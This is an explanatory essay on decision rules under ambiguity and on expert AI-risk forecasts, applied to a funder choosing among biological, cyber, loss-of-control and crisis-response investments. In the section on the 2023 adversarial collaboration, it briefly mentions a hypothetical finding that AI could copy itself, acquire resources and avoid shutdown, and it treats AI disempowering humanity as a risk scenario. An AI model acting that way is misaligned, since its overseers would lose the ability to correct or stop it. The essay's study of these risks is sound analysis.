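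Nobody could estimate the floor f precisely enough to know that it falls in the narrow band where cyber hardening is the best choice, but a funder may not need to. Justifying the safeguards only requires showing that each threat has at least a one in five chance of being the one that occurs, which is a weaker claim than any exact set of three probabilities. The floor matters even less to a funder who judges investments by the harm that remains. On the figures used earlier for that comparison, the safeguards leave the least harm both in total and in the worst case, so they are the best choice whatever f is.

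Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, but they weakened his sure-thing principle. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) lists two of the axioms. Under the first, mixing two options, in the same proportion, with something that has the same value in every scenario should not change how the two rank. Under the second, a mixture of two equally good options should be at least as good as either. For instance, at a floor of one sixth, cyber hardening and crisis response both have a lower value of 20. Splitting the budget equally between them raises the lower value to 22.5, because cyber hardening does worst in a biological attack and crisis response does worst in a loss of control, so each partly offsets the other's weakness.

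*A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) recounts Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's objection to the first axiom. Suppose a funder prefers crisis response to the safeguards only because its payoff depends less on which threat occurs. Now suppose either option would get just 1 percent of the budget, and the other 99 percent would go to something with a known payoff. Hardly any uncertainty is left, so the funder might reasonably switch to the safeguards for their higher average payoff, but the axiom forbids this.

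### Keeping every option that could be best

A second rule, which decision theorists call E-admissibility, discards an option only if no probability assignment in the set makes it the best. With a floor of 0.25 on each scenario's probability, the most likely scenario can have a probability of up to 50 percent. If a biological attack has that probability, biological defences average 47.5 points and the next best option 27.5. If a cyberattack does, cyber hardening leads by 37.5 to 30, and if a loss of control does, the safeguards lead by 52.5 to 27.5. The rule therefore keeps all three options and discards only crisis response. It would discard another only if the floor rose above about 0.29, which would require evidence that the scenarios are almost equally likely.

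The two rules can contradict each other. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. Of six bets on the coin, three are each best under some probability in that range. A fourth pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands and has the highest lower value, but it is never the best. When the floor is below one sixth, crisis response also has the highest lower value without ever being the best.

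A third rule, maximality, is more lenient. It drops an option only if a single rival has a higher average under every assignment in the set. At a floor of 0.2, it keeps crisis response, because each of the other investments has a lower average than crisis response under at least one assignment. At 0.25, it drops crisis response, because the safeguards have a higher average under every assignment. As *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out, maximality and E-admissibility both reduce to ordinary expected value when the set has one member, so a Bayesian would have no objection to either rule in that case.

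If the funder can split the budget and payoffs are proportional to money, the conflict between the first two rules disappears. Spending about 31 percent on biological defences, 45 percent on cyber hardening and 24 percent on the safeguards averts 32.6 points in every scenario. For any floor up to about 0.28, no other use of the budget has a higher lower value. The split is also among the best options under one assignment of probabilities in the set: 32 percent for the biological attack, 39 percent for the cyberattack and 29 percent for the loss of control. With equal weights it averages 4 points less than the safeguards alone, which is a modest loss for a result that doesn't depend on the probabilities.

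### Weighing the probabilities smoothly

The lower value depends on one extreme assignment and ignores the rest. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses every member of the set. The chooser gives each assignment p a weight μ(p), works out the option's average payoff under it, and passes that average through a function φ before adding up:

V(c) = Σ_p μ(p) × φ(average payoff of c under p)

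*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) notes that if φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value with the mean of the assignments. If φ flattens as it rises, a low average under one assignment lowers an option's value more than an equally high average under another raises it, so the chooser is averse to ambiguity.

The table is based on three equally weighted probability assignments, each of which gives a different scenario 80 percent and the other two 10 percent each. It shows the certain payoff that would be just as good as each investment.

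| Shape of φ | Biological defences | Cyber hardening | Loss-of-control safeguards | General crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.3 | 30 | 36.7 | 25 |
| Logarithm | 23.2 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Minus one over the square | 14.8 | 22 | 16.1 | 23.3 |

As φ becomes more curved, the winner changes from the safeguards to cyber hardening and then to crisis response, the same order as when the floor falls. The advantage over the first rule is that a far-fetched assignment with a small weight has only a small effect. But a funder who could not put weights on three scenarios now has to put weights on the possible weightings and choose a curve.

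### How averse to ambiguity are people?

Ellsberg's choices suggest that people dislike unknown odds, but do not show how strongly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Exactly one asset would pay out. One of the three had a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. A person could avoid the ambiguity entirely by buying equal amounts of those two.

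Dembo and colleagues fitted a rule that mixes the worst and best cases, much like Hurwicz's. The fitted degree of pessimism was mostly just above one half, where the rule is the same as expected value, so the aversion was mild on average, but it varied a good deal between people. The rule explained the choices of 43 percent of people better than a single probability did, while a single probability was better for 45 percent.

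These results suggest that a planner should not assume the public wants strong protection against unknown odds. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, since the participants were dividing an experimental budget and had no reason to think one unknown state was more likely than the other. They also cannot show how a government should choose, because they only describe how people do choose.

### Belief and Plausibility

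People who discuss AI catastrophe often ask for each other's "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will bring disaster. Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that this number mixes up several questions. The paper illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but doesn't know what is on the other three.

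One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Two sides certainly have no star, so the other four could have one, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the gap between them is ignorance. Someone asked for the probability might instead answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

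Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will occur, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent could hold the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] or the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first means that the expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, and the second that the expert has almost no evidence either way. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI gave extinction a probability of 0.25 and a group of sceptics gave it 0.001. The two groups could in principle have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only about the evidence against extinction and how much they don't know. To find out whether this is so, he recommends that policymakers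 also ask experts how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which assumes that the unknown part would turn out like the known part. That is a substantial assumption for the second triplet, where 99.6 percent is unknown. Splitting the unknown part evenly instead would give a probability of 0.499 rather than 0.25. The triplets therefore show how little evidence supports the probability, but they do not provide a better estimate.

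### Unreliable and conflicting experts

If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses someone of murder, a jury has 80 percent Belief in the accused person's guilt. The other 20 percent is ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right. Lohn treats AI experts the same way. An analyst who considers an expert 30 percent reliable multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The 30 percent is a judgement too, though an expert's reliability may be easier to judge than the future.

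To combine two experts' views, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe and 0.85 to safety, the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8, and neither assigns anything to ignorance. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expects catastrophe and the other expects safety. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other values by 0.71 so that they sum to 1.

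| How the analyst reads the experts | Rule | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant about the rest | Either | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Certain of safety for the rest | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Certain of safety for the rest | Yager | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| The same, but 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 |
| The same, but 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.408 | 0.516 |

An analyst can therefore report a Belief of anything from 3 to 32 percent from the same two statements, "15 percent" and "20 percent". Most of that spread comes from how the analyst interprets the rest of each expert's answer, and asking the extra questions would remove that part. The analyst would still have to choose a rule, and Lohn admits that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

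Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have often read the same papers, so a combined figure may count the same evidence twice. Lohn suggests handling such cases with logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging, which turns the two discounted triplets into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

### From Belief to a choice

Lohn aims to describe and communicate risk, and he gives no rule for deciding what to buy. His method comes from a theory that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, which did not cover decision-making, according to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018). Researchers have since proposed many decision rules, most of which combine expected value with a rule for choosing under ignorance, such as Wald's or Hurwicz's.

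The investment example illustrates such a blend. The floor f can be read as the Belief in each scenario, since it is the share the evidence definitely assigns to that scenario. The evidence for the other two scenarios, 2f, counts against it, so its Plausibility is 1 − 2f and its triplet is [f, 2f, 1 − 3f]. With a floor of one sixth, this is the same triplet as the die's.

At that floor, the evidence leaves half of the total probability unassigned, and the choice of investment depends on the funder's attitude to that half. If the funder assigns it to each investment's worst scenario, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, cyber hardening and crisis response tie for first place with 20 points. If the funder divides it equally among the scenarios, the safeguards rank first with 36.7 points.

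High Plausibility is also a poor guide to funding. Lohn expects that, because so little is known about AI, the figures will be alarmingly large, which may prompt bolder policies. But any threat that nobody has studied will have a Plausibility close to one, even if someone invented it. A funder who ranked threats by Plausibility would favour the least understood, whether or not they were dangerous.

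### Where the models in an ensemble come from

A set of probabilities can also come from models. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, describes how Risk Management Solutions, which sells forecasts to insurers, uses 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will strike the American coast. The firm starts with two models. One predicts strikes from past strikes, and the other predicts storms in the Atlantic and then estimates how many will reach land. The firm then adds versions that include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, bringing the total to four.

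The firm then makes two variants of each to reflect a scientific dispute about why the 1970s and 1980s were quiet. If a natural cycle was responsible, another quiet period may come. If the cause was particles in the atmosphere that cooled the sea, another may not come, so the forecast is higher. The variants bring the total to twelve, and a simple long-term average is the thirteenth.

Agreement among twelve of these models would be weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent ones, because the modellers produced them by combining a few choices in different ways, and all of them rely on the same short record of about 300 storms. An average that weights every model equally also changes when somebody adds a near-copy of an existing model, even though nobody has learned anything new. For similar reasons, some climate scientists think that the spread of an ensemble shows only the minimum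 uncertainty a planner should allow for, since the truth may lie outside it.

Many users nevertheless average the models, weighted by how well each one reproduces the past. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg object that this discards the spread, which is information about how much scientists know. The weights are also unreliable. Usable hurricane records go back 120 years at most, yet British regulators require insurers to hold enough money to fail at most once in 200 years. There are also dozens of ways to score a forecast, and they can rank the models differently. Insurers who distrust the average sometimes multiply it by a safety factor, but they have no principle for choosing the factor.

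### Wider sets for bigger decisions

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg prefer the confidence approach, which Brian Hill developed. The decision maker uses several sets of probabilities, each inside the next. Wider sets are less precise but deserve more confidence. The decision maker then judges how much is at stake. A personal or institutional standard, which they call cautiousness, determines how much confidence those stakes require. The decision maker takes the narrowest set that reaches this level and applies a rule to it, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

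They use an invented insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models give probabilities from 0.61 to 0.92 percent. The insurer must charge at least the expected payout plus $5,000 for the capital it has to hold. The weighted average probability, 0.72 percent, gives a minimum price of $5,720. Doubling the average to 1.44 percent for safety raises the minimum to $6,440, but that probability is well above the highest estimate.

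Under the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model and widens the range by adding the next best, one at a time. Ranges that use up to four models count as low confidence, five to eight as medium, and nine or ten as high. The eighth model was built for another region, so the insurer sets these boundaries to keep a decision from depending on it. The contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer judges the stakes moderately high and asks for medium confidence. The narrowest range at that level is 0.68 to 0.76 percent. The top of that range is the worst case for the insurer and gives a price of $5,760.

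That is only $40 above the price from the average, because the capital cost makes up most of the price. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and spread the capital cost among them, the minimum prices would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with the confidence approach and $1,690 with the doubled figure. The confidence approach gives the insurer a reason for its margin and keeps that margin from being excessive. The example does not show that an insurer using the approach would do better over the years.

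An AI funder could use the same procedure with the floor f. For a small pilot grant, a floor of 0.3 might be enough, and the funder would buy the safeguards. For a year's budget, the funder might want enough confidence to require a floor of 0.18, which favours cyber hardening. For an irreversible decision, the floor might fall to 0.1, which favours crisis response. This partly answers the complaint that f is arbitrary, because the funder sets f by a stable policy instead of choosing it each time. But somebody still has to decide which floor goes with which level of confidence.

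The approach also helps AI funders least where they most want help. Human extinction has the highest stakes and some of the poorest evidence, and both are reasons to use the widest set. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg accept that when models are unreliable and the stakes are high, the right range may be wider than any the models support. They accept that in the extreme it may run from 0 to 1, which turns the rule back into plain maximin.

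### Ensembles for AI risk

Climate and hurricane modellers agree on much of the physics, but there is no comparable agreed theory for modelling harm from advanced AI. In 2026 a workshop of 22 experts considered how to model that harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports an emerging consensus that the field should expect many models rather than one, partly because users have different practical needs. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear about the threshold, while a funder comparing defences needs one that shows how each defence interrupts the path to harm.

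The other reason is uncertainty about the models themselves. Jackson and colleagues argue that if models with different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates should rise. If the estimates differ, the differences indicate which assumptions matter most. They add that models can give different estimates of the size of a risk and still identify the same defences as best, which may be enough for a decision.

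A funder needs that kind of agreement. Suppose a second model halves every payoff in the table. The two models give different estimates of the harm each defence averts, but the same ranking of the four investments under any weights. Suppose a third model matches the table except that the safeguards avert 60 points in a loss of control instead of 100. With equal weights, the safeguards now average 23.3 points and fall from first place to last. The funder can ignore the first difference, but the second is worth studying, ideally by testing whether the safeguards avert at least 90 points in a loss of control, the figure at which their average equals that of biological defences.

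Agreement among models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Models of AI risk often draw on the same capability tests and small group of experts, and some now use estimates from language models. The workshop also discussed building models from shared components, such as a common list of the steps in a cyberattack. That would make the models easier to build and compare, but their agreement would be weaker evidence because a mistake in a shared component would appear in every model that used it.

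Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to weight models by their predictive skill. Models of AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can, so their weights would have to come from judgement, and the ensemble would bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. The workshop lists how to combine the models' outputs as an open question. Until it is resolved, comparing how the models rank the investments is probably safer than averaging their numbers.

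The models may also leave out some scenarios. Participants suggested that many current methods give something like a lower bound on total risk, because each covers only some of the ways harm could occur.

### Indecision

A funder who sets a floor of 0.25 and keeps every option that could be best must still choose among three investments with one budget. Bayesians complain that such a rule gives no further advice just when the funder needs it. Its defenders can reply that the evidence does not favour any one of the three, and that a method that picked one would hide this. The rule is still useful because it excludes crisis response, and the funder can openly use other considerations to choose among the rest.

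One such consideration is security: the philosopher Isaac Levi, who championed E-admissibility, allowed a chooser to compare the worst results of the options that pass that test. If the funder compares their lower values, this procedure selects the safeguards when the floor is above 0.2 and cyber hardening when it is below. It never selects crisis response, which no probability would make best, even though crisis response guarantees a larger payoff when ignorance is great.

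Indecision can also do harm over a series of choices. Suppose the funder has bought biological defences and a partner offers to exchange them for the safeguards. Both options are permissible, so the funder may accept. The partner then offers to exchange the safeguards for biological defences that avert one point less in every scenario than the original ones. This exchange is also permissible if the funder compares only those two options. Together, the two permissible exchanges leave the funder worse off in every scenario. A funder who remembers the first option can refuse the second exchange, but a ministry whose staff and priorities change every few years may not remember.

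### Changing course when news arrives

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule usually identifies a best investment, but it can lead a funder to abandon a plan for no good reason. Suppose the floor is 0.1 and the funder will soon learn whether the threat is a cyberattack. A cyberattack would come too soon for any investment to help, but the funder will buy one if the threat is something else.

Before the news, a plan to buy the safeguards is worth 0 in a biological attack, 0 in a cyberattack and 100 in a loss of control, so its lower value is 10. A plan to buy crisis response is worth 30, 0 and 15 in the same three cases, so its lower value is 4.5. The funder therefore plans to buy the safeguards. The news then rules out a cyberattack. The funder updates every probability assignment in the set, and the probability of a loss of control now lies between one ninth and eight ninths. The lower value is now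 11.1 for the safeguards and 16.7 for crisis response, so the funder buys crisis response instead.

The funder had already planned for this news, so the news gives no reason to change the plan. The reversal happens because a cyberattack was the worst case for both plans, and once it is ruled out, each investment has a different worst case. A Bayesian avoids the reversal by following the sure-thing principle, since both plans do equally well in a cyberattack. E-admissibility also avoids it here, since it keeps both biological defences and the safeguards as options before and after the news. Troffaes notes that the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared the two rules and argued against choosing by the highest lower value when decisions are made in stages.

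The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the reversals disappear if the set contains every combination of a probability for the news with a probability for what follows it. In the example, one such combination pairs the highest probability of a cyberattack, 80 percent, with the lowest later probability of a loss of control, one ninth. Loss of control then has a probability of about 2 percent, although the evidence had ruled out anything below 10. With this larger set, the funder plans to buy crisis response from the start and keeps to the plan, but must disregard some of the evidence to do so.

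Another remedy is to commit in advance, for instance by signing a contract to fund the safeguards if a cyberattack is ruled out. This works when someone can foresee the news and write it into the contract. But news about AI is often unforeseen, and a funder who had already committed the budget could not respond to it.

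## Whether expert probabilities are good enough to rank investments

A funder who assumes that the probability of a loss of control is at least 0.2 relies on someone's judgement, usually that of experts. How far to trust that judgement depends on what the funder wants to know. A government setting its total spending needs to know whether a risk is, say, 1 percent or 0.01 percent. Someone dividing a fixed budget needs to know at least which risks are larger. To compare two investments, they also need to know how much each would change the risk it addresses. Experts might be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

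### Three routes to a probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust a subjective estimate.

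Induction needs a good reference class. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for their business. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Forecasters could have treated Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, they have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

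Scientists can use deduction to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size, which lets them extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they couldn't infer from this whether people could control the system.

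That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. The reasons forecasters give for their numbers are mostly speculation, for example that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, the companies that lose by it can ask for reasons, and they cannot check a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to limits on AI development, less to a government that buys vaccines, and least to a charity that spends its own money.

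### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on everyday questions is almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events, though people often rely on such a record when a forecaster can't explain a number. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never reports less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters give slightly different numbers for one event in a hundred and the same number for the rest.

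The logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Another, the Brier score, uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report, the two forecasters' average scores differ by roughly ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. Luck shifts an average over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N), so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, respectively, before the difference is larger than the effect of luck. With ε at 1 percent, that means a hundred million forecasts on the logarithmic score and a trillion on the Brier score.

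Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare events. In their calculation the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from events on which they would have agreed. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough to tell them apart on the logarithmic score. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because correct ones would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. Researchers could run such a test, although a forecaster who did well on floods and coups might still be wrong about AI.

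The estimates may also be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that occurs. Forecasters who consider a wide range of probabilities plausible do best to report the mean, which a few high values can pull well above the median. A funder who goes by expected value needs the mean, however, so this last effect is less of a problem.

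### Why declining to estimate does not settle the matter

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can show that the risk is 10 percent, nobody can show that it is negligible either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor state confidently that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high.

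Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they examine only how estimates could be too high. This rule is defensible for a ban, since an unconvinced government can leave things as they are. It does not help a funder divide a fixed budget, because money withheld from loss-of-control safeguards goes to biological defences or cyber hardening, which also need justification.

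In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, repeats the Bayesian point about implicit probabilities. He adds that economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and he wants to track beliefs about existential risks in the same way.

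Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probability estimates make policy debates clearer. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

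Even if a funder must rely on some probability, an expert's estimate may be no better than the funder's own unstated one. Karger acknowledges that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that officials find it easier to rely on analysts who explain how something would happen than on a number from a crowd.

### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on distant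 questions for predicting one another's answers.

The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

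| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This gives little reason to prefer the experts' figure for extinction, because the results are about what AI can do, while much of the dispute over extinction is about whether people would lose control of it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50,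 but it cost $7.50. A funder therefore cannot correct such forecasts by assuming that technology always advances faster than people expect.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found no significant relation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would score well until a catastrophe happened, so its success is not evidence that the risk is low.

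Combining forecasts helped. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But a median cancels errors in different directions, and most participants had erred in the same direction on these AI results.

### What eight weeks of discussion changed

The participants may not have understood one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave 22 people more time. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how far experts in general disagree.

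At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent, which is 250 times higher. Lohn used the same two figures to illustrate Belief and Plausibility. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their final medians were 0.12 and 20 percent, still more than 160 times apart, and many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes. Both sides could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the disagreement.

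The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Another strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. But the sceptics thought there was only about a 1 percent chance of that finding, so they expected their estimate to change by less than 0.02 percentage points on average.

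The groups agreed more about the distant future. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics estimated a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to spend. A funder who accepts the sceptics' dates could pay for research now and buy safeguards later, while one who accepts the concerned group's dates has little time to wait.

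For some decisions, the gap between the two groups' risk estimates matters less than its size suggests. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that $10 billion of AI safety spending over a decade pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Suppose each group's risk is spread evenly up to 2100 and the catastrophes are similarly severe. To pay for itself, the spending would then have to remove about a tenth of the sceptics' estimated risk for the decade, or about 1/1,700 of the concerned group's. Both groups could support the programme if they believed it worked that well, though they would still disagree about whether to spend fifty times as much.

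### Two ways to average the same forecasts

A funder who consults people with such different views has to combine their answers. In one survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as a power-seeking AI system going on to disempower humanity. An analyst then built thousands of artificial forecasts by taking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the six together. These forecasts had an arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent and a geometric mean of about 1.6 percent.

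The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. The geometric mean in this case uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For n forecasts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the combined odds are

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

and the combined probability is G / (1 + G). If three experts give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or just under 1 percent. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4 percent, most of which comes from the highest estimate.

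The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of several accounts is true but doesn't know which. Suppose a bet has either a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of winning, and both are equally likely to be the real figure. Someone who takes many bets like this will win 25 percent of them, so it is worth risking $20 to win $80. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9 percent, so someone who relied on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

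The geometric mean is suitable for combining expert estimates of the same quantity, based on similar evidence, if each expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. On that assumption, an estimate of 1 in 10 deserves no more influence than an estimate of 1 in 1,000. But a few very low answers can lower the result substantially. When the analyst discarded outlying answers from the survey, the geometric mean rose from about 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

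Forecasts of AI catastrophe do not fit either assumption exactly. The sceptics start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group starts from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. A funder who thinks either group could be right has good reason to combine the two groups' forecasts using the arithmetic mean. Within each group, people share a view of the world, so their differences may be closer to random error and the geometric mean is easier to defend.

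The choice of average can also decide which investment to buy. On the payoffs in the table, a funder prefers the safeguards to biological defences if a loss of control is at least nine tenths as likely as a biological attack. Suppose that both groups put a biological attack at 5 percent, a figure made up for illustration, and a loss of control at their final probabilities in the study, 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The funder then buys the safeguards if it uses the arithmetic mean for a loss of control, which is 10.1 percent, but biological defences if it uses the geometric mean, which is 1.7 percent. Using the geometric mean lowers the ranking of threats that experts disagree about. If every expert thought a loss of control more likely than a biological attack, both averages would rank it as more likely.

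### What 272 experts can say about the order of the risks

Ranking the risks might be easier than estimating how likely each one is. Karger notes that in the tournament, people who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about others, perhaps because they thought the world was more fragile. Two people can disagree widely about the probabilities and still rank the threats the same way, for example if one person's probabilities are all double the other's.

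The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find that order. Experts from 37 countries answered in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual, with no new precautions, and once assuming pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
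|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

These estimates cannot be compared directly with the tournament's, because a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

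The order of the risks is not much more reliable. Three risks tie for first place on severity, and the fifth, false information, scores 3.44. The ranking also depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when they named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth on severity. Even the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the experts' lists.

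The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. One risk could rank higher than another because its specialists are more anxious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own subjects, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting. The survey can help a funder identify a broad group of risks that experts take seriously, but it gives little reason to prioritize the first risk in that group over the fourth.

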